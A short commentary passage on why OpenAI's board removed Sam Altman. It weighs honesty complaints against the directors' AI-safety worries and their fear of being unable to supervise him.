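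Some of the complaints were about honesty and had little to do with AI safety, including those about Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund and his alleged treatment of executives. The board of an accounting software company might have fired a chief executive over the same things, or more likely have warned him first. It is harder to know how much the directors' worries about AI affected how they judged his behaviour. A director who already feared that Altman was moving too fast could easily have mistaken a careless remark for a lie.

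Swisher was probably right about the tension but wrong to treat it as the direct cause. The directors feared that they could not supervise Altman, and they cared about supervising him partly because of what OpenAI was building. Altman himself had said in 2023 that it was important that the board could fire him. Video Highlight's *You should, unfortunately, be worried about Sam Altman*, a summary of a later video about him, mentions this remark.
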